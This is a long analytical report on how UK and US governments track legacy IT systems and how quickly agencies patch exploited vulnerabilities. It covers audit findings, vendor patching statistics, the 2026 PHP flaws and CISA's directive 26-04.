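The count rose by 40% in ten months, from 228 to 319. Some systems did fall out of support, but much of the increase probably came from organisations looking harder or reporting for the first time. A department that reports no legacy systems may have modernised everything or may never have checked. A rising count can be good news, because an agency cannot isolate or replace a system it has not found.

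### Missing lists and changing definitions

DSIT surveyed more than 500 leaders at 120 public organisations for its review, and about 15% of respondents could not estimate how much legacy technology they had. The defence, interior and justice ministries had classified their legacy technology, but most public bodies were only starting to build registers. Officials told MPs that the information was hard to access and scattered across many public bodies. The MPs called it "unacceptable" that the centre of government did not know how much legacy technology there was in total.

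The numbers outside Whitehall could be much larger. City AM's *Taxpayers on the hook over ‘dangerously outdated’ government IT systems* covers a think-tank report by Laxshia Ganesharatnam and Joe Hill, in which a single NHS trust listed 371 legacy systems, more than the 319 that all 28 organisations together had listed by January 2025. A company that runs data centres backed the report and could gain from replacements. The counts may also not be comparable, because a trust that includes every old scanner and ward program will get a higher number than a ministry that includes only its main systems.

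The 28% figure also depends on the definition of legacy. DSIT noted that the government's definition was narrower than the one most private companies use, so the figure would have been higher under theirs. The government replaced its definition in August 2026. Under the new one, a system will be classed as accepted, legacy, or "action-required", which means it will become legacy within 12 months unless somebody acts. The "action-required" category lets a department budget for a replacement before support runs out.

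*Updated Definition of Legacy IT* ties each threshold in the new definition to the risk appetite of whoever is responsible for the system, so a cautious department could classify a server as legacy while a less cautious one accepts an identical server. The definition is meant to provide a uniform measure, but the government's new figures will be hard to compare between departments unless it sets common thresholds.

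DSIT suspended reporting in 2025 because of the burden on departments. So when a member of the House of Lords asked in April 2026 how much of their legacy technology departments had fixed or switched off since January, the minister Baroness Lloyd could not give a figure, according to her answer on Parallel Parliament. Murray had said two months earlier that DSIT did not hold central information on all departments' plans for their riskiest systems.

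The UK government planned to gather better data on legacy technology in autumn 2026, according to *Understanding our digital systems*, part of its digital roadmap. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) had criticised the government's lack of a clear plan and named legacy systems as one of four barriers to digital government. In reply, the government promised an action plan for a modernisation taskforce by the end of 2026. By October, when UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reported that promise, the government had abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the committee's chair asked who was now in charge.

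The Audit Office of South Australia's *Review of legacy ICT systems* (2026) went to the state parliament in June. Audits like this can follow individual systems more closely than a national survey, but each covers one government and uses its own tests.

### Marking one's own work

Most of the figures above depend on agencies' own reports. Britain has compared such reports with independent checks, but not for its legacy systems.

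Until 2023 the Cabinet Office's Government Security Group asked departments to rate themselves against minimum security measures. It estimated from their answers that 25% of government organisations met them in 2022. In April 2023 it introduced GovAssure, in which departments assess their most important systems and outside reviewers check the results. In the first year, 35 departments assessed 72 systems, and reviewers checked 58 of them.

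The reviewers found serious gaps in many departments' basic controls, including keeping track of equipment and software, watching for intruders and planning how to respond to an attack. The Security Group told ministers that the risk to government was extremely high. MPs noted that the results were substantially lower than the Cabinet Office had expected, even though officials had already estimated that three quarters of organisations were below the minimum.

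Computer Weekly quoted the government's security chief, Vincent Devine, as telling a Public Accounts Committee (2025) hearing in March that officials "were probably unrealistic in relying upon self-assessment". He also said they had recognised the scale of the risk more slowly than they should have.

A second year of checks produced similar results. In April 2026 Michael Brunton-Spall, a deputy director in the Government Cyber Unit, told peers that two years of results showed significant gaps and widespread weakness in the same three areas, according to the National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). Half of the technology leaders in DSIT's survey were confident that their own organisations had a low risk of a breach, while DSIT called the cyber risk to the public sector critically high.

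Officials excluded legacy systems from GovAssure because many of the recommended controls cannot work on old technology. That is a sensible reason, but it means the independent reviewers checked the systems most likely to pass. For legacy systems, the government still has only departments' own risk ratings, which the auditors said lacked detail and mixed security with other problems.

GAO's method is less prone to this bias. Its staff scored all the systems on the same 16 attributes, so an agency could not make a system look safer by giving it a lower risk rating. But the agencies still chose which systems to submit and supplied much of the information.

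### How age turns into exposure

The National Audit Office notes that legacy systems are often more vulnerable to attack, partly because they contain known vulnerabilities. After support ends, the list of published flaws can only grow, and attackers have time to try them. Brunton-Spall added that basic protections are very difficult to fit to legacy systems, and that trying to repair these systems can cause outages.

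Age alone does not make a system dangerous, however. The six systems on GAO's list that still had full support were 48 years old on average, while the four without it averaged 34. A maker can keep supporting a mainframe for decades if enough large customers pay for it. The age difference may not hold more generally, because GAO gave points for both age and lack of support, so a younger system needed other serious problems to make the list.

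Exposure also depends on who can reach the system. A benefits program from the 1970s might run on a mainframe that accepts connections only from terminals in one office, so an attacker would have to break into that office's network first. A three-year-old firewall or remote-access gateway at the edge of the same network can be more exposed, because it has to accept traffic from anywhere on the internet. When its maker publishes a flaw, attackers can start looking for unpatched devices the same day, and a successful break-in gives them a way into the network.

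Recent attacks fit this pattern. The low-skilled attacker of February 2026 targeted devices with weak passwords, and the PHP attackers compromised firewalls. An inventory sorted by age would put the 1970s mainframe at the top and the firewall near the bottom, but an agency that wanted to reduce break-ins quickly would often start with the firewall.

Old government systems can lose the protection of being isolated when a new website is put in front of them. DSIT found that many British services have a modern front end and old, manual processes behind it. People can apply online for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, but caseworkers then retype the details into several legacy systems. This wastes staff time, but it also puts a person between the web form and the old systems. The tax authority's COBOL systems need extra software to share data automatically. Such software avoids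 retyping but creates a new route into programs whose developers probably never planned for outside connections.

Governments will continue to face pressure to connect more systems. Estonia offers an online option for 99% of its public services, while about half of British central government services still have no digital option. Each new online service gives attackers something else to probe. If Britain caught up with Estonia by adding websites to its existing systems, its exposure would rise while its share of legacy systems stayed the same.

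About 55% of British central government organisations said that more than 60% of their systems were in the cloud. But DSIT found that most moves to the cloud copied the old systems with little redesign, which leaves the flaws in the old programs in place.

Isolation is also less useful against an attacker who logs in as a member of staff. Oliver Neuberger, who runs a security practice at the consultancy Accenture, told the same committee that attackers had shifted from breaking through a network's outer defences to exploiting stolen identities, weak suppliers and badly configured cloud services.

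The government needs to know which of Britain's legacy systems departments have isolated to judge how dangerous those systems are, but the National Audit Office found that the government had no detailed assessment of this. External scans can reveal some of the danger without relying on self-assessment. By February 2026, more than 700 public bodies had joined a government scanning service that was finding, and helping to fix, over 100 critical vulnerabilities a month. These scans cannot show what an intruder would find after getting in.

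Old systems can make a break-in more damaging as well as more likely. In October 2023 attackers encrypted or destroyed many of the British Library's servers and stole about 600 gigabytes of data on users and staff. The Library was still rebuilding a year later. The National Audit Office said underinvestment in technology and security had contributed to the severity of the attack. By March 2024 the Library had put its direct extra costs at £600,000, and the chair of the Public Accounts Committee later cited an estimate of £7 million to date. A system that no supplier supports and few people understand is likely to take longer to rebuild than one an agency can buy again.

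### Smaller governments with less help

National audits leave out many of the bodies that people deal with most. GAO's 24 agencies do not include states, cities or water utilities, and the National Audit Office excluded local government. In a report covering 2023 to 2025, WaTech (2026), Washington State's technology agency, found that the state's agencies continued to rely on legacy systems, which constrained modernisation and took up much of their staff's time.

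Small public bodies can expose their systems by trying to save money. A water utility might add remote access so that one engineer can watch several pumping stations. That would connect old control equipment that previously couldn't be reached remotely. With few staff, the utility may not notice when the remote-access software needs a patch.

British councils have the smallest share of digital and data staff in the public sector, 2% of their workforce compared with a benchmark of 4%. They depend heavily on outside suppliers, and a few companies provide most of their systems for child social care and elections. Attackers who find a flaw in one of those products may be able to use it against many councils. Brunton-Spall told peers that ransomware attacks on councils had disabled social care systems and cut off front-line staff from information they needed to protect vulnerable people.

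American states and towns have looked to the federal government for some of this help, but that help has shrunk. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency whose cuts Ji and Lohn criticised, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. That September, federal funding also ended for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which warns state and local bodies about attacks. The centre began to rely on membership fees, which the small towns that most need the warnings are least able to afford.

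Britain has had more trouble filling government technology jobs than keeping them funded. In 2023–24, one in three cybersecurity roles in central government was vacant or held by a temporary worker, and in several departments more than half were vacant. A typical cyber specialist in central government earned 35% less than someone in a similar private-sector job. In 2024, half of the government's recruitment campaigns for digital and data staff failed, up from 22% in 2019.

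## How quickly are fixes installed, and why so slowly?

Organisations install most fixes for flaws under attack within about a month, but they rarely patch every affected machine, and some machines never get the fix. The best evidence concerns the KEV catalogue, the US list of known exploited vulnerabilities maintained by CISA. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully patch one rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*.

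Qualys, which scans customers' computers for flaws, supplied Verizon with an analysis of more than a billion patching records from over 10,000 organisations. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) reports a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it, the same as a year earlier. Qualys also sells patching tools, so it benefits if readers think their current methods are too slow.

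### How 9 days and 43 days can both be true

Qualys records each flaw on each machine separately. If an agency has the same flaw on 200 laptops, that makes 200 records, and each one closes when its laptop gets the fix. Verizon measures how long a flaw takes to be "fully patched", which apparently means the time until the organisation has patched all 200.

| Measure | What it counts | 2024 | 2025 |
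|---|---|---|---|
| Share fully fixed (Verizon) | One flaw across a whole organisation | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to full fix (Verizon) | One flaw across a whole organisation | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median time from detection to closure (Qualys) | One flaw on one machine, if somebody closed it | 9 days | 9 days |
| Share open 28 days after KEV listing (Qualys) | One flaw on one machine, closed or not | 27% | 35% |

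The last machine can take much longer than the typical one. Suppose staff patch each machine independently and at a constant rate, with a median of nine days. The chance that they have finished all *n* machines by day *t* is then

(1 − 2^(−*t*/9))^*n*

With 19 machines, that chance reaches 50% at about day 43. Organisations had closed 91% of Qualys's 2025 records by the end of the period. If each machine independently had a 91% chance of getting its fix, an organisation with 14 affected machines would have a 27% chance of fixing them all, which is close to Verizon's figure of 26% fully fixed. Real machines are not independent, because a team that overlooks one old server tends to overlook others like it, so the calculation shows only that the two companies' figures are compatible.

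Both medians also leave out repairs that nobody finished. Organisations fully fixed barely a quarter of the flaws in Verizon's study, so the 43 days can describe only those. An agency that fixed its easy machines within a week and never fixed the rest would have a median of a week or less.

A survival curve, which medical researchers use to follow patients after a diagnosis, avoids this problem. Qualys measures time from the day CISA lists a flaw and plots the share of affected machines still unpatched over the following weeks, so machines that never get the fix are still counted.

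Even survival figures depend on which flaws a company includes. In the main part of its report, Qualys says 12% of critical flaws in 2025 were still open 90 days after listing. The appendix it prepared with Verizon gives 21% at 91 days. Tenable, a competitor of Qualys, found in May 2026 that more than half of affected machines were still unpatched in nearly every product category. Tenable probably gets a much worse result because it averages by category, so a rarely used programming tool counts as much as Windows.

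### A heavier workload

The survival curve improved for two years and then got worse.

| Year to October | Records | Open after 7 days | After 28 days | After 91 days | After 364 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68.7 million | 61.5% | 44.6% | 32.4% | 18.0% |
| 2023 | 120.8 million | 70.7% | 34.8% | 19.4% | 7.3% |
| 2024 | 295.8 million | 60.0% | 27.0% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| 2025 | 527.3 million | 68.1% | 35.0% | 20.6% | 9.0% |

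Qualys blames the workload, which grew 7.7-fold in four years. That growth overstates the rise in attacks, because the KEV catalogue was new in the first year and has grown since, and Qualys says most of the increase came from more records per organisation. Verizon's count of flaws is a better guide to the burden on staff. The median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024.

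The median organisation had 11 flaws to fix in 2024 and 16 in 2025. If it had fully fixed them at the average rate, which fell from 38% to 26%, it would have fixed about four each year. Combining a median with an average gives only a rough estimate, but the result fits the explanation that organisations could finish about the same number of repairs each year while the number needed grew.

The nine-day median excludes flaws that were still open, so it is weaker evidence that speed held steady than it seems. Part of the decline also happened before CISA listed the flaws. On the day of listing, 80% of affected machines were unpatched in 2024 and 86% in 2025, which accounts for about two thirds of the eight-point gap a week later. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) adds that Qualys's customers closed 63.7 million records before CISA had listed the flaw, 30% more than the year before,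 but the total number of records grew by 78%. Some organisations may have become slower to act without a listing. CISA may also have listed flaws sooner after their patches came out, which would leave less time to patch beforehand.

Alex Pinto, the Verizon study's lead author, thinks patching has reached its limit ("We have reached the speed of light", quoted in IT Brew's *By the numbers*). In every year of the Qualys data, about 60% of records were still open a week after detection, despite three years of new tools and rules. Pinto advises organisations to expose less to attackers instead, for example by dividing up their networks.

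But organisations can sometimes go much faster. Tenable (2025) studied 17 flaws in devices at the edge of networks, such as firewalls. Even the slowest industries took only about a week on average to fix the one in FortiManager, a program that controls many firewalls from one place. An organisation usually has few copies of such a program and may treat a flaw in it as an emergency. It probably can't treat the other 16 flaws that way at once, so organisations seem to be limited more by how many urgent repairs they can handle than by how quickly they can make any one.

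### Laptops in days, servers in months

Office computers get fixes fastest. Qualys looked at 52 well-known flaws and found that the median time to patch laptops and other staff devices was consistently under 14 days. For servers and network equipment, the median was often months. It was 232 days for a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE network software, 125 days for one in WebLogic, which runs business applications, and 116 days for one in Veeam's backup software.

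Qualys concludes that organisations should automate patching, since automatic updates already reach most laptops. But automation may not explain the whole difference between laptops and servers, because restarting a laptop interrupts one person for a few minutes, while restarting a central server can stop a service for everyone who depends on it. The old tax and benefits systems that governments rely on are more like servers.

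The machines patched last account for most of the danger. Joining the points on the 2025 survival curve with straight lines gives an average of about 70 days of exposure per record in the year after listing, compared with a mean of 36.5 days for closed records. About three quarters of the exposure came after day 28, when many managers would have moved on to the next flaw.

Fixes for Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft support tool, followed the same pattern. Attackers were using the flaw 30 days before its disclosure in 2022. The average affected organisation in the Qualys data had about 400 vulnerable machines and took 23 days after disclosure to fix roughly half of them. A year after disclosure, about 15 were still vulnerable. The period after day 23 accounted for 70% of the total time that machines were exposed after disclosure. By then, ransomware gangs had joined the government-backed hackers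 who first used the flaw.

About 47 million of the 2025 records were still open at the end of the period. The share still open fell by only 0.7 percentage points over the last 84 days, so nobody seems to have been working on most of them. Qualys suggests old system designs, unclear ownership and restrictions on when staff may make changes as reasons, but its records can't show which of these applied.

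The slowest fixes probably take longer than Qualys's data show, because the data cover only the machines its paying customers scan. A forgotten server in a land registry, for example, would not be included.

### How governments compare

Most of these figures mix public bodies with companies. Tenable's 2025 study is more useful here because it compared average patching times by sector. One of the 17 software flaws it covered was in Cisco firewalls, and spies had used it in the ArcaneDoor campaign. US federal civilian agencies had seven days to fix it after CISA listed it in April 2024, while the government sector took 116 days on average to patch it.

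A few very slow repairs can't explain the 116-day average. Tenable published its study within a year of the listing, so no repair in it could have taken much more than 364 days. Even if every machine that missed the seven-day mark took the full year, at least 30% of machines must have missed it to produce that average. The deadline may not have applied to all of them, since Tenable's government sector may include state, local or foreign bodies.

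Government was still among the three fastest sectors for that flaw. Education, energy and shipping were the slowest. For other flaws the order of the sectors changed completely:

| Flaws in | Fastest sector's average | Slowest sector's average |
|---|---|---|
| SonicWall firewalls | 6 days (engineering) | 52 days (consulting) |
| Juniper network equipment | 80 days (shipping and transport) | Over 420 days (food and drink) |
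| Fortinet firewalls | 172 days (software and technology) | Over 260 days (consulting) |
| Ivanti remote-access gateways | Over 260 days | Almost 300 days |

In this sample, patching speed depended more on the product than on the sector. Consulting firms were the slowest to patch SonicWall and Fortinet firewalls but the fastest to patch Citrix gateways, which still took them 160 days. The fastest sector to patch the Ivanti flaws took five times as long as the slowest sector took to patch SonicWall. A government that wants to patch faster should therefore look at how hard each of its products is to update, and consider that when buying new ones.

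Tenable also sells security tools, and these 17 flaws are a small part of the KEV catalogue. Tenable's figures predate the 2025 slowdown, so particular agencies may now install fixes faster or slower than the figures suggest.

### Why a fix waits

Patching records show when a machine was patched but seldom why the patch was late. Some of the delay is deliberate, as when an agency tests a patch or waits for a scheduled outage. Qualys attributes slow server patching to restrictions on downtime, fixed times for making changes, and manual installation.

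These steps can add up to weeks even when nobody neglects the work. Suppose an agency allows changes to a payments system once every 30 days. A patch that comes out on a random day waits 15 days on average for the next slot. If staff first test it for 14 days, the average wait is 29 days. If a committee then needs a week to approve it, the wait is 36 days. Fewer, larger outages are easier on the public, but they leave security flaws unpatched for longer. With one slot every 90 days, the same patch would wait 66 days on average.

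Halving the test to seven days would only reduce the 36-day wait to 29 days, while allowing changes every week would reduce it to about 25. Doing both would reduce it to about 18. Weekly changes are much easier when a payments system runs on two machines, so that one can take over while staff update the other, but old systems often lack a second machine.

Contractors can also delay fixes. Winter and Satter (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say* that on 5 October 2026 the FBI removed an employee of the consultancy Accenture over a breach that exposed personal details of thousands of bureau staff. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach* that the bureau's cyber chief blamed the contractor's failure to apply an available fix. Woollacott (2026), in *Accenture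 contractor removed over blunder in lead up to FBI breach*, identified the unpatched software as Oracle PeopleSoft, which large organisations use to manage their staff.

If one person can miss a patch and nobody else notices until the data are gone, removing that person does not fix the process. An agency that outsources patching still needs its own scan to check the work. Verizon's data suggest that suppliers often leave such work unfinished. Nearly half of the breaches in its 2026 study involved a third party, and only 23% of third-party organisations had fixed all their gaps in two-step login for cloud accounts, Help Net Security reported. Resolving half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions found took almost eight months.

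Other fixes are delayed because nobody knows that a machine needs them, as happened at Equifax. Median installation times leave out this delay because they count only from when somebody detects the flaw. Software past support gets no patches, so a faster approval process doesn't help it.

### The PHP flaws as a test

In October 2026, security agencies told organisations to patch critical PHP flaws immediately or take their systems offline, according to *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026). Few administrators could have missed the warning. Yet InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had been installed.

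The largest web hosts did better because they received the fixes privately before the public release. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) says he had expected mass hacking, which did not come. He credits the early distribution, since one large host can protect many websites at once. These probably included the sites of small public bodies with no security staff. He also notes that the flaws were hard to exploit, so it is difficult to tell how much fast patching helped.

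Nine days after the release, Whittaker wrote that much of the internet was still vulnerable and that patching would continue for some time. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm WatchTowr saw attempts to exploit both flaws on the day of the release, but did not establish how many organisations the attackers had got into.

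InfoQ reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches came out. If attempts like that one succeeded, the flaw was a zero-day after all. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found the flaws on their own.

The second round of PHP patches, which fixed seven critical flaws according to Arghire, came on 19 November, 29 days after the first. An organisation that needed 43 days to patch every machine would have finished the first round on 3 December, two weeks after the second came out. Its staff would have had to choose between finishing the first round and switching to the second. Switching is usually better if the new version contains both sets of fixes, but approval for the old version may not cover it.

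### When the patch breaks the system

Patching in a hurry can cause its own problems. On 17 November 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, began to have outages on NSANet, its internal network for classified information. The agency closed its headquarters to most employees that evening. The next day it staggered arrivals because logging in put the most strain on the network (Matishak, 2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*).

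Jay Clayton, who oversees the US spy agencies as director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's network disruption to PHP patching. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) quotes him as saying that it had caused some systems "to not come back up when you patch them as expected". CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources who gave the same cause. The NSA mentioned only "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and said its mission-critical capabilities were fully operational. The disruption lasted three days, and some restrictions on staff were still in place on the fourth.

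The NSA has far more technical staff than almost any other public body, and it still had this trouble four weeks after the October patch came out. A network failure at a benefits agency could be worse, because it would stop payments to people who need them. Administrators who remember such a failure have good reason to test the next patch for longer.

Whether an agency should test a patch before installing it depends on how easily attackers can reach the system. Suppose a failed patch stops service for three days and a break-in stops it for 60. If the chance of a break-in is 0.5% a day, testing for five days adds a 2.5% chance of one, or 1.5 lost days of service on average. If testing cuts the chance of a failed patch from 25% to 5%, it saves only 0.6 days on average, so the agency should patch at once and keep a way to undo the change. On an isolated network where a break-in is ten times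 less likely, five days of testing adds only 0.15 lost days, and the agency should test first.

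## What makes governments patch faster?

Agencies patch faster when someone sets them a deadline, and probably also when someone tells them which of their machines are vulnerable. Most published results come from the governments that run the patching programmes, and few include a comparison group. AI has made it easier to find flaws in government code, but there is no evidence yet that it speeds up patching.

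### American deadlines before 2026

CISA can issue binding operational directives, which US civilian agencies must follow. The directives do not apply to the military, state governments or companies. Before a 2015 directive set the first patching deadline, agencies sometimes took 200 to 300 days to fix a vulnerability, according to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2021). The 2015 directive gave them 30 days to fix critical flaws that government scanners found on their internet-facing systems.

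GAO found that agencies were fixing 87% of these flaws on time by 2017, but that share then fell. Over the four years GAO examined, agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 flaws within 30 days, or 69%. Officials blamed the decline on the 35-day government shutdown of late 2018 and early 2019.

The shutdown can't be the whole explanation. MeriTalk, a news site that covers federal technology, reported that in the fiscal year that ended almost three months before the shutdown began, 52% of agencies fixed critical and high-severity flaws on time, against a goal of 80%. The Department of Homeland Security, which CISA belongs to, lowered the next year's goal to 70%. In April 2019 it issued directive 19-02, which cut the deadline for critical flaws to 15 days and set a 30-day deadline for high-severity flaws.

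These deadlines depended on severity scores, which were a poor guide to which flaws attackers use. CISA estimated in 2021 that attackers had exploited only about 4% of published vulnerabilities, and some of those had medium or low scores. In one attack on Microsoft's Exchange email servers that year, intruders combined four flaws, none rated critical.

Directive 22-01, issued in November 2021, created the KEV catalogue, which began with 290 flaws. Agencies typically got two weeks to fix recent flaws and six months for older ones. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) found that most entries added from spring 2022 onward had a three-week deadline. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek notes that the directive set no penalty for missed deadlines.

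CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue only when it has evidence of attacks, so attacks always begin before the deadline is set. CISA reported in 2021 that attackers had used half of the exploited flaws within two days of disclosure. A three-week deadline is too late to stop those attackers, but it can protect an agency from later ones, like the ransomware gangs that began using Follina after government-backed hackers did.

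### Did the 2021 directive work?

CISA's own figures are favourable for the directive. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* (Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, 2023) reported that the share of KEV flaws left open for 45 days or more fell by 72% in the agencies that the directive covered, and by 31% among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's free scanning but had no binding deadline. If both groups had started with 40% of their KEV flaws open that long, the share would have fallen to about 11% in the agencies and about 28% in the other group.

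Between 2022 and 2023, the share of Qualys customers' affected machines still unpatched fell by 22% at the 28-day mark and by 40% at the 91-day mark. Those figures are a rough guide to the general trend at the time. A 31% fall at 45 days is about what that trend would predict, so the free scanning may have added little. The agencies' 72% fall is much larger than the trend would predict.

The directive probably accounts for some of that gap, but not all. Federal agencies could also see their open KEV flaws on a shared dashboard, and most have more security staff than a small town. The catalogue opened with many old flaws, and clearing that backlog once would have lowered the share even if agencies fixed new flaws no faster. GAO has also asked CISA to address data quality issues in the programme that monitors agencies' networks, which makes any figure drawn from it less reliable.

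Another CISA comparison avoids the differences between organisations by looking at how agencies treated different flaws. They fixed KEV flaws nine days faster on average than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. But agencies could have produced that gap by moving staff from other repairs to KEV flaws, which would slow those other repairs. This would still be worthwhile, since attackers never use most flaws.

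Edwards, who works for the security ratings company Bitsight, provides an outside check using the company's scans of internet-facing systems at more than a million organisations. The scans could detect about a fifth of the flaws in the KEV catalogue. Federal agencies were 63% more likely than other organisations to fix a KEV flaw by its deadline. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations fixed 34.2%.

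The average difference across all deadlines was about 15 percentage points. If that is a 63% improvement, the share of deadlines met went from roughly 24% to 39%, so federal agencies still missed most of them.

Edwards's comparison doesn't account for the size of federal agencies, which are large, and larger organisations patch faster in his data. Comparing agencies with companies of similar size would be fairer. Government bodies as a whole, including states and towns, were highly exposed and slow to patch, so the rest of government looks worse than federal agencies. The directive could explain that difference, but so could federal agencies having more money.

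Edwards also found that organisations usually fixed flaws faster when the deadlines were shorter. This is weak evidence that deadlines speed up patching, since most organisations in his data did not have to meet them. CISA also gives short deadlines to urgent flaws, which people tend to fix first anyway. Flaws with a one-week deadline were nearly twice as likely as others to have a known link to ransomware.

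### Directive 26-04 and its four questions

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced the 2019 and 2021 directives with directive 26-04. CISA (2026) gave AI as one reason, because it may shorten the time between a patch and the first attack. For each flaw on each machine, an agency now needs the answers to four questions:

- Can someone outside the agency's network reach the machine?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
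- Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions. Each agency must find out for itself which machines outsiders can reach and keep that information current. The four yes-or-no answers make 16 combinations, each with a deadline of three days, 14 days, 60 days or the next major upgrade. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) explains which deadline applies to each combination.

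For example, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*, reported that the October PHP flaw could let attackers take control of government web servers without a password, so the answer to the last question is total control. This example assumes that attackers could also automate the attack. The last three rows of the table show milder flaws for comparison.

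| Flaw and machine | Reachable from outside | In KEV | Automatable | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP flaw on a public website, patch just released | Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| PHP flaw on a public website, after listing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| PHP flaw on an internal server, after listing | No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
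| Milder flaw, listed | No | Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |
| Milder flaw, not listed | No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
| Mildest flaw, not listed | No | No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade |

The PHP project released its patch on 21 October, so under the first row, the repair would have been due on 24 October. CISA actually gave agencies until 29 October, according to Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026). The first solid confirmation of attacks came on 27 October, between those two dates. The 2019 directive would have allowed 15 days from detection, until early November.

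Under the 2021 directive, an agency had no deadline until CISA had evidence of attacks. Directive 26-04 also sets a three-day deadline for flaws that are dangerous enough, even without that evidence. This earlier start may matter as much as the shorter deadline, but it only works if CISA publishes its assessments of flaws within hours of a patch coming out.

### What an agency has to do in three days

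For flaws in the KEV catalogue that give an attacker total control, agencies also have to check whether someone has already broken in, because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. This requirement, which the directive calls forensic triage, is new.

The check also adds work to the three days. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, sets out CISA's recommended timetable, which starts when the flaw enters the catalogue. Within two hours, staff should work out whether the flaw needs this treatment. Within 24 hours, they should save evidence, install critical patches and begin to contain any affected systems. They have to save the contents of a machine's memory before switching it off, because switching it off erases them. By 48 hours they should be analysing the evidence, and by 72 hours they should have a written report. A small agency may not have anyone trained to do this.

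Agencies that can't patch a vulnerable system can disable it or take it off the internet, according to *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026). Inside Privacy reports that taking a system offline can extend its deadline. But by Tenable's reading, a KEV flaw that gives total control keeps its three-day deadline even on an internal machine. If so, an agency with such a flaw in a website running an unsupported version of PHP could disconnect the site from the internet on the first day and still have to shut it down by the third.

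CISA expects the new system to save work overall. At one large agency, 1% of the flaws had a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. On a network with 100,000 open flaws, though, 1% would be 1,000 repairs due in three days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

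Edwards's data support Beardsley's doubts. If agencies fixed a constant share of the remaining flaws each day, fixing 53.6% in seven days would mean fixing about 28% in three. To fix 80% in three days, they would have to work nearly five times as fast. They may achieve part of that speedup by putting off the 60% of flaws that can wait, but only if the people who would have fixed them can also fix the urgent ones.

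### Compliance by December 2026

The new deadlines had not taken full effect by early December, so no record of compliance exists yet. According to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, agencies had to update their policies by 7 August and must start following the timelines on 7 December.

The PHP deadline of 29 October was an early trial, but there is no public count of how many agencies met it. DiMolfetta wrote on 27 October that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear. The NSA's outage suggests that some parts of government were still patching PHP in mid-November, although CISA's directives don't cover the NSA's classified networks.

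The directive also has limited power over suppliers, like the one whose employee missed the FBI's PeopleSoft patch. The legal alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that the directive does not apply to contractors, but that CISA told agencies to review their contracts. A supplier would have to meet the deadlines only once its contract required it, and rewriting contracts takes time.

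Unlike agencies, cloud suppliers could lose their federal customers if they don't comply. From 7 December FedRAMP requires them to follow new rules that match the directive, and after 7 March 2027 it will withdraw certification from any that do not. Comparing the two groups in late 2027 could in principle show how much difference a penalty makes, though cloud companies also automate more of their patching.

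### Scanning services

Some governments scan public bodies' systems from the outside and report any flaws to the owners. CISA does this free for state and local governments and infrastructure operators that sign up. Britain's Vulnerability Monitoring Service covers 6,000 public bodies, looks for about 1,000 types of weakness, and tracks each one it finds until someone fixes it. The British results below come from the UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession* (2026), and the American results come from Cybersecurity Dive.

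| Service | What it measured | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US free scanning, August 2022 to August 2024 | Average time to fix | 60 days | 30 days | −50% |
| UK service, weaknesses in domain records | Median time to fix | 50 days | 8 days | −84% |
| UK service, other weaknesses | Median time to fix | 53 days | 32 days | −40% |

The 84% in the British headline applies only to domain records, which direct a website's name to the right computer. A wrong record can let an attacker send visitors to a fake site, but an administrator can often correct it by editing a line of text. The 40% figure for other weaknesses is a better guide to how fast agencies patch software.

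Some of the British improvement may come from a change in what officials measured. The government says it counts time from when it alerts an organisation. It also says that before the service existed, a weakness in a domain record could go unnoticed for nearly two months, about as long as the "before" figure. If the old figure includes time when nobody knew about the problem and the new one does not, the two are not comparable. However, the backlog of critical domain weaknesses also fell by 75%, which is harder to explain by a change in measurement.

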